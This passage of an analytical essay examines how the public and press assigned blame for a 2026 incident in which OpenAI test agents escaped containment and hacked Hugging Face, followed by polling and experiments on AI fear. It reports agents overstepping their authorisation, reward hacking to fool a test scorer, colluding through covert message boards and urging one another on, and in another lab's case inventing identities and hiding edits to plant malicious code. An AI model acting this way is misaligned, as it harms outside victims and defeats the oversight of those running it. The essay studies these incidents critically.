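On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that normally block it. It had meant to run the test without internet access, but the models found a way online and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test.

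The press changed its account of the cause at once. The day after its first article, Axios published *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes headlines from CNBC, which reported that OpenAI's models broke out to hack Hugging Face, and ABC7, which reported that OpenAI's technology acted "on its own". Hugging Face titled its detailed account, published on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

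Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details about the intrusion from OpenAI, including how the AI had rationalised its behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to accept what the intrusion implied.

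Some of the proposed remedies stayed the same after the attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Willison thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models was hurting defenders. Both kept the lesson Hugging Face had drawn when it still suspected a criminal. OpenAI also offered defenders more access to its models, but it added remedies aimed at its own tests and training.

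| Date | Source | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown attacker using an unknown model | AI models that defenders can run themselves |
| 20 July | Axios | Unknown attacker | AI tools for defenders |
| 20 July | Underhill | "Attackers" | Ordinary security measures |
| 20 July | Paganini | "Attackers" | AI tools for defenders |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models, trying to pass a test | Tighter test environments, monitoring, better alignment, access for defenders |
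| 25 July | Delangue, in ITPro | An autonomous agent, in OpenAI's hands | Publication of the details, computing for defence |

### How far this was an experiment on blame

The intrusion comes closer than any of the other cases so far to a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher change one thing and leave the rest much the same. The agents' actions stayed the same while the known cause changed, much as Carro and Lagnado kept the bank theft in their study the same and varied who had decided on it. Axios covered both versions on consecutive days.

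The coverage before the admission is more useful than the coverage after it. Faced with an unexplained harm, Hugging Face and the reporters reasonably but wrongly assumed that a person was behind it. The misattribution hypothesis predicts this mistake, but it also predicts that earlier stories about misuse make the mistake more likely. Testing that second prediction would require a comparison group of reporters who had never heard of the 2025 espionage campaign or anything like it. They would probably have written "attackers" too, because nearly every earlier break-in had a person behind it.

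The early articles are also almost a single observation, since all of them relied on Hugging Face's post, which had already used the word "attacker". In the social amplification framework, Hugging Face was the first station, and it chose a cause that the articles then repeated. The bank's security staff had the same influence in the invented version of Paul's case.

The change in coverage after 21 July shows only that reporters believed OpenAI's confession, which meant they no longer had to infer the cause. The involvement of a famous company could also have affected the coverage, whatever its models had done. These articles also don't show what readers believed, which would have to be measured with polls and experiments.

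Identifying the attacker correctly depended heavily on OpenAI. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still couldn't identify the model. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If OpenAI had kept poor records or stayed silent, people might still think that a criminal was behind the intrusion. Other unsolved attacks could have a similar origin, though nobody has shown that any do.

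### What the investigations found

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

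They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents handed out work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Finding solutions to the test, the motive OpenAI had first reported, was usually secondary. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read a published description of ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's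 version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes describing the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records also support the main facts, but the finding about motives depends more on the model's interpretation. It comes from a classification of 100 agents that the investigators did not have time to check carefully.

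### Why models told to hack were misaligned

OpenAI had removed some safeguards and asked its models to hack something, so it may seem odd to call the result misalignment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection about a run of such incidents, telling Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

But OpenAI had asked for something much narrower. Each task named a piece of software and a flaw in it, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions made clear that the agent should use no other method. If a student in a locksmith's exam couldn't open the lock on her desk and broke into the company that printed the exam, she wouldn't be doing what her examiners asked, even though they had asked her to pick a lock.

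The agents' written reasoning suggests they recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. It concluded, "We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment.

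Such text may not show how a model reached its decision, as Summerfield and colleagues argued about the blackmail study, but the agents' actions are consistent with what it suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Only a handful considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none did.

A few agents refused. One wrote of the others' actions, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this second case as an example of agents adopting goals from one another. It complicates the question of who gave the orders, because some agents were following instructions from other agents rather than from a person.

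The intrusion therefore belongs with Anthropic's security exercises that reached real systems, because people chose the goal, the agents chose how to pursue it, and the victims were real. Unlike in the blackmail test, nobody wrote the scenario to provoke bad behaviour. According to Wijk and colleagues, the unreleased model does not seem to have been one that OpenAI had built to behave badly. However, the blackmail researchers deliberately closed off the milder options, and some ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, which had a similar effect by accident. The agents could still have stopped and said that they couldn't complete the task.

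### From reward hacking to a break-in

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI traced this response to reward hacking during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way of setting one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time that way and was also rewarded.

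Baum's inequality helps explain why broken tasks do so much damage. Honest work never succeeds on an impossible task, so a trick that works once in 20 attempts earns more reward if nobody catches the cheating. The same trick would earn less than honest work on a task the agent could solve 30% of the time. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but acknowledges that it can't find them all.

OpenAI's staff searched old training records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training that contributed to the unreleased model. The agents had also learned in training to contact one another through channels OpenAI had not provided. Qi and colleagues had already deliberately trained a model on tasks open to cheating, and it attacked other organisations to get an answer key. OpenAI left loopholes in its training tasks unintentionally, so the intrusion is evidence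 that ordinary training can have a similar result.

That evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues confirmed what the agents did and what they had been told to do, but their agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI writes only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the behaviour.

### The argument over "rogue"

By late August, headlines such as TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) had given the behaviour a popular name, "going rogue". Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, complained that stories of this kind had dominated the summer's technology news, although he thought the finances of AI companies deserved more attention. Newspapers tend to prefer harms with a culprit, so a theft like Paul's might have received little coverage. Newport's complaint is evidence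 that the first cases were novel enough to attract coverage without a culprit.

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. He still took the incidents seriously and described them at length. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, went further, arguing that the word lets companies like OpenAI "off the hook" by making software responsible for their decisions.

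Higgins was writing about incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. Agents with routine research tasks had struggled to collect data from websites, including Australian and US government sites, and resorted to hacking. He takes "rogue" to mean that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and he doubts that OpenAI had prohibited the hacking. Even if he is right, his objection doesn't apply to the Hugging Face agents, because they had instructions to use one flaw in one program and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet.

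It's also a poor excuse for hacking that nobody told the agent not to. Paul never told his agent not to rob a bank, because he assumed he didn't need to. The September incidents seem closer to his case than the July intrusion does, because the September agents had an ordinary goal unrelated to security.

"Rogue" does mislead people about the cause, though for a reason neither critic gives. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents were doing more of what training had rewarded, whereas the word suggests they had turned against their training. It also suggests they were exceptions, but nearly all the established users of the message board joined the attack. A reader who pictures a rebellion will probably want stronger containment, and may never ask what the agents had learned to do for a high score.

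### The company as a third culprit

In most of the stories so far, the blame could fall on a malicious user or a misbehaving model. In the Hugging Face case, it could also fall on OpenAI, which built the model and ran the test, and the best evidence against the company comes from its own account.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. By 5 July, agents had gained administrator control of an internal service and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July problem had not understood that agents were communicating with one another or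 why that mattered.

OpenAI also had monitoring systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not used them on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants put more blame on a developer who had done too little testing than on the AI that chose to rob the bank. Readers who knew OpenAI's history of missed warnings might judge OpenAI the same way. That would not make the company a bad actor in the sense that Marta is, because it might have been careless without intending any attack. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", but also pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly.

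Blaming the company can lead to two different remedies, because OpenAI was responsible for both the test environment and the training. Someone who mainly blames the environment will want better containment. That would have protected Hugging Face, but the underlying problem remains if the model still cheats whenever it gets stuck. Containment also wouldn't help Paul, because his agent needs the internet to be useful and so can't be sealed inside a test environment.

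OpenAI replies that its customers get protections that the test lacked. When it repeated ExploitGym tasks with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI designed this measurement after the intrusion, when it already knew about the dangerous behaviour, so the improvement may not carry over to new situations. Anthropic saw this problem with the blackmail test, where one of its models did very well on the familiar scenes and much worse in unfamiliar ones.

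OpenAI's plan addresses both faults. The company is isolating its tests more strictly, extending its monitoring and setting clearer rules about who can stop a run. It is also changing the training to reward models that recognise a broken task and either ask for help or stop. People who blamed OpenAI but knew nothing about reward hacking could therefore support the right remedy by demanding that the company fix its models. Demanding only a better sandbox would leave out the changes to training.

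### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion as an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. Later disclosures make this description harder to accept. Anthropic soon reported that its own models had got into real systems during security exercises, and it later attributed those incidents to misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of failure while testing leading models' security skills. According to Techdirt, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, and some of the messages contained malicious code. The institute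 noticed only because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some posted under a name that looked identical to an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. If so, the wiki's owners were in the same position as Hugging Face before 21 July, but for much longer. They could see that somebody was impersonating an administrator, and would naturally have suspected a human troublemaker.

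By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators might consider problematic, according to an Axios report that Higgins quotes. The number is hard to interpret because some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies tried to make models misbehave, and a problematic incident may be far less serious than a break-in. The disclosures show that the Hugging Face agents were not unique, but not how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

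### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the sponsors named the intrusion as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

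The same article dates the draft to 13 July, before the public had heard of the intrusion. The sponsors had therefore already chosen their remedy, though the timing makes it look as if the new explanation had produced it. The intrusion gave them a better argument for that remedy.

The bill would also require developers to report events including a loss of control, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but it exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, so on a plain reading OpenAI would not have had to report the incident that the bill's sponsors named.

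A shutdown order could have stopped the agents only if someone had known they were loose. They regained internet access on 8 July, and Hugging Face shut them out of its systems on 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to connect its models with the intrusion came on 19 July.

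## What the public fears, and what reading about AI danger changes

By the autumn of 2026, Americans had read about AI agents that people sent to do harm and about agents that did harm without orders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

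The figures don't show why people fear villains more. Stories like ChaosGPT's may have taught them to, as a supporter of the misattribution hypothesis might argue, or they may have thought about both dangers and decided that villains were the greater one.

### People can fear both

Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

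Many people must have given both answers. Those who did not choose humans as the greater worry make up 33% + 2% + 12% = 47% of the sample. Even if all of them were concerned about survival, another 73% − 47% = 26% must have shared that concern and still chosen humans. So at least a quarter of Americans feared AI systems even though they worried more about bad actors.

Neither question separates Marta's theft from Paul's very well. Someone worried about survival may have been imagining a terrorist using an AI system. "Autonomous AI agents" would include both Paul's agent and ChaosGPT, which made its own plans to carry out its user's order. A person who blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on OpenAI's carelessness could have counted it under either answer.

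A CBS News poll came closer to describing misalignment. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because a person can fear agents acting alone but fear humans more. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults from the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. Only 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

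These results depend heavily on the options people are given. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who will accept a pause seem to prefer a milder option when there is one. Quinnipiac's 52% and 33% might also both have been lower if people had been able to say they feared humans and agents equally.

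In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver they interviewed, was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. Those trucks would be doing exactly what their owners wanted, with no criminal or misaligned agent involved.

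### Did opinion change after July 2026?

A poll can show whether the Hugging Face intrusion changed what people feared only if it asked the same question before and after. Quinnipiac did this with a question about AI's effect on daily life. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a monthly Ipsos poll that has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. Several pollsters have also asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and YouGov (2026) gives one for May.

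| Question | Before the intrusion | After OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters) | Below 39% | 36% in August, 39% in September |
| Is AI developing too fast? | 63% in February (Pew Research Center), 71% in May (YouGov) | 64% in October (Ortutay and Sanders) |
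| Do humans or agents worry you more? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | No earlier figure given | 52% humans, 33% agents |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, and Quinnipiac described the result as little changed. This is not strong evidence that the intrusion didn't affect people, because a break-in at a company most of them had never dealt with could make them more afraid of agents without changing what they expected AI to do in their own lives.

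The 3-point rise in the second row is too small to rely on. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so chance could explain the rise.

The third row shows why nobody should build a trend out of different companies' polls. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked an answer about speed. Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that opinion hardly moved. Among Pew's respondents who had a view, however, 75% (63 out of 84) said AI was moving too quickly, and AP-NORC's 64% in October looks like a fall from that figure or from YouGov's 71%. The differences between the questions could easily account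 for all of this.

The clearest increase in worry came before July. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's 55% in March was an 11% increase on April 2025, presumably meaning 11 percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% over the same period. Responses to Pew's broadest question changed much less. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in late June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

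Worry can also fall. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The best-known dangerous agent in 2023 was ChaosGPT, and agents were far more capable by 2025. The amount of damage agents can do therefore doesn't alone explain how people answer this question.

Even a large rise in worry after July would have been hard to attribute to one event. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger AI poses to humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive called for American companies to slow down together. In the Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Someone who became more worried that month could have been reacting to those calls.

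### Where the ranking could have come from

Quinnipiac's poll didn't include a group who had never heard about malicious users, so it can't show whether such stories made people fear humans more than agents. The timing is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that people fear whatever kind of culprit was in the news most recently. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", and the summer's biggest AI story had ended with OpenAI admitting that nobody had ordered the break-in. If that explanation were right, more than 33% should have picked agents. But nobody collected an earlier figure, so 33% could be a large increase.

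People also had other reasons to choose humans. Most adults have encountered a scammer or know someone who has, but very few have encountered an agent that broke the law on its own. This would fit Pachur's finding that deaths among people participants knew predicted their estimates about causes of death.

Others may have been thinking of companies or governments rather than criminals. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who expects those leaders to use AI against the public would naturally say that humans were the greater concern, even without having heard a story about a hacker.

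This distrust did not make most people dismiss the leaders' warnings. Landymore reports that only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, which suggests that people who share David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives are a minority. But the question was about executives' general warnings, and some people who believed those might still doubt a staged test in which researchers had written the agent's emails.

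The ranking could also come from a mistaken idea about how AI works. Anyone who literally believes that AI can only follow orders, as many of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed seemed to, has to choose humans in Quinnipiac's question.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested knowledge of this kind more directly. Just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could assess its ability to avoid being shut down. The best-known evidence about shutdown at the time came from staged tests such as Anthropic's, so most people either hadn't heard of those tests or had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. People with higher knowledge scores were more likely to think that the risks of very advanced AI were good reasons not to develop it. But cautious people may also read more about AI,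 so this doesn't show that learning about it makes people more cautious.

The public may still be right to fear malicious users more than misaligned agents, because nobody knows which will do more harm.

### A comparison with AI researchers

If people feared misuse mainly because they didn't understand AI, researchers should fear it much less. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey of people who had recently written papers on AI. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three per answer.

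| Category | Share of answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
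| Overuse | 3.3% | Relying on AI too much or using it unnecessarily |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Blind trust or careless use |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That total is a poor match for Quinnipiac's 52%, because a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much isn't using AI to harm humanity. Malicious use alone is a better comparison, and it came up in more answers than alignment and existential risk combined.

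One researcher wrote that they worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", not about an AI that goes rogue by itself. This person clearly distinguished the two dangers. The answer also supports the suspicion that some of Quinnipiac's respondents were thinking of institutions when they chose humans.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead think the emphasis on use reflects the familiar view that a technology and its creators are neutral and only its users cause problems. Researchers may find this view comfortable because it blames somebody else. But two-thirds of the same researchers agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, so many of them were not simply excusing themselves.

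Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-like ability, was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Someone who expects AI to remain a limited tool has good reason to worry mainly about who uses it. Yet even in the first group, very few people put existential risk or alignment first.

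The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion in late 2026. People answered it in June and July 2024, before agents had done any serious damage, and only about 5% of those invited completed it. About three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, and few can have studied misalignment for a living. News stories about misuse could have influenced them, as they could the general public. The survey does show that people who know far more about AI than the average voter can also worry more about misuse.

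British surveys suggest that some of the public's concern about misuse predates news of the espionage campaign run with Claude. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose harms from a list, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in 2023, two years before the campaign became public. All three are usually deliberate acts by people or companies.

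### What a frightening text changes

Unlike a poll, which measures beliefs formed over years of varied reading, an experiment can control what people read. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and asked for their opinions before and after they read a set of articles. The researchers kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

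Most participants read neutral articles about language models or about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube and Amazon. Half of these articles used anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were human. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The two versions were otherwise much the same.

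This wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including blame and fear of losing control of AI. The result for the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results for the AI's own responsibility and for fear of losing control were also inconclusive.

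Critics such as Glyn Moody had complained that calling agents "rogue" makes them sound human. The experiment gives some reason to think such words matter less than the events a reporter describes. But nobody was harmed in the neutral articles, so readers had no crime to explain. Such wording could have more influence in a report of a break-in whose cause was still uncertain.

Another 97 participants read excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One article compared the power of future AI with that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues measured this group's opinions before and after reading and reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are if there was a real change than if there was none, or the reverse.

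| Opinion | Result | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | More negative | 147,324 in favour of a change |
| How much safety testing can achieve | Less confident | 37 in favour of a change |
| Users' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 4.8 against a change |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | Little or no change | 3.3 against a change |
| The AI's own responsibility for harm | Inconclusive | Too weak either way |
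| Humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive | Too weak either way |
| AI replacing human workers | Little or no change | 7.0 against a change |

The first result is overwhelming evidence that opinions moved, though a Bayes factor doesn't measure how far. Reading a few alarming articles made people think worse of AI. A general tendency to look for bad actors would also have led them to put more responsibility on users, but there was no noticeable increase. This is the best experimental evidence so far that worry and blame can change separately.

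The blame results need careful interpretation. Participants read short accounts of harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most to least responsible. The three ranks always add up to 6, so if the user and the developer each fell by a tenth of a place on average, the AI would have to rise by two-tenths. Two changes too small to notice could produce a larger one for the AI, which may be why its result was inconclusive when the other two were not.

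The result for loss of control is more surprising, because warnings about catastrophe would seem most likely to increase that fear. With only 97 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Some participants may also have been worried already, which would have left less room for an increase.

Another problem is that, to avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after the articles to measure views on blame, loss of control and safety testing, and everyone saw the questions in the same order. If the later questions about testing tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall even if the articles had no effect. The later accounts could also have hidden a real change in blame by making users look less responsible. The comparison between human-like and plain wording avoids this problem because both groups answered the same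 questions, but the main analysis had no such comparison for the frightened readers. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read the warnings described the chatbot in more human terms the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere they call 2.9 weak. If the effect is real, frightening articles might encourage people to think of AI as having its own intentions. That could help them accept that an agent chose to steal, but it could also lead them to blame greed for a bad habit that training had rewarded.

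The warnings covered several dangers at once, and Hou and colleagues did not compare articles about malicious users with articles about misaligned systems. One of their questions about safety testing was how far it could prevent harmful use, which is mostly about misuse. The fall in confidence therefore doesn't show that participants learned about misalignment. The study also gave them better conditions for learning than ordinary life does. Participants were paid to read whole excerpts and had to pass a test on them, whereas many of the people who heard about ChaosGPT probably saw only a headline.

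### What moves people to act

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Such standards could help with both thefts if they covered both whether models refuse harmful requests and how they behave when nobody asks for harm. People could support the standards without knowing which problem the standards solved.

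Supporting something in a poll takes little effort, however. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, a person would have seen each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3.3), each time alongside a different set of messages.

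Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall.

The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it measures only how the messages compare with one another. The lowest-ranked message could still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked might persuade few to do anything beyond choosing it. With three messages on each theme, a single bad one can also lower the average. One message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt reality was largely responsible for the poor score on mental health.

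Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk did poorly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. A poor score also doesn't necessarily mean that people disbelieve the message. In the Politico poll eleven months later, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. People may accept the danger and still find a message about their job more compelling.

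The study didn't measure worry or blame, so it can't show whether a story about a malicious user makes people misunderstand a misaligned agent. The closest comparison it offers is between weapons of mass destruction, which usually bring a human attacker to mind, and existential risk. But those themes differ in much more than who is at fault. For example, people are familiar with weapons but not with extinction caused by AI.

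Paul's theft would make a better test. It involves no deaths or exponential growth, and anyone with a bank account can imagine being the victim. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about why extinction fails to move people, a message about an agent that robs a bank for an honest customer should be much more effective, even though training is the cause in both cases.

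## Arguments over using frightening demonstrations as warnings

When researchers asked Americans which warnings about AI they found most compelling, messages about extinction came last. Some people in AI safety hope that events will persuade the public where arguments have not. They use "warning shot" to mean a harmful or alarming event, limited in scale, that could lead society to act before a worse one happens. OpenAI described its models' attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot "for us and for the world". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make politicians act. If a real accident can make politicians act, a staged one might too, without harming anyone.

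### What a warning shot has to do

To work, a warning shot has to come while there is still time to act. It has to shock people, happen suddenly enough for them to notice, and differ from what they expected. They have to see AI as the cause and want limits on AI rather than more of it. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready. The condition about limits assumes that restraint is the right response, so people who mainly want better computer security could consider a warning shot successful without it.

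The table applies these conditions to the two kinds of story. The entries are judgements from a handful of cases.

| Condition | Malicious-user incident | Staged demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| In time | Yes, such incidents already happen | Yes, researchers choose the date |
| Shocking | If it does visible damage | Sometimes, though nobody gets hurt |
| Sudden | At first, but frequent attacks become routine | At first, but repeated tests become old news |
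| Unexpected | Not very, since criminals adopt most new tools | Yes, unless people think the scene guaranteed the result |
| AI seen as the cause | Partly, alongside the culprit | Yes, unless people blame the researchers |
| People want limits on AI | Often they want AI for defence instead | Uncertain |
| Policy ready | Yes, such as identity checks and prosecution | Less so, because few people know how training works |

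People can see AI as the cause of a harm without learning about misalignment. A reader may correctly conclude that AI made Marta's theft possible and still not know that an agent could steal while working for an honest customer.

A warning can also prompt the wrong response. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that opposes building superintelligent AI, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might reply that bad actors had always been the real danger, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. A week after OpenAI's admission, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the intrusion as the warning that cyber defenders had feared. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for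 a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

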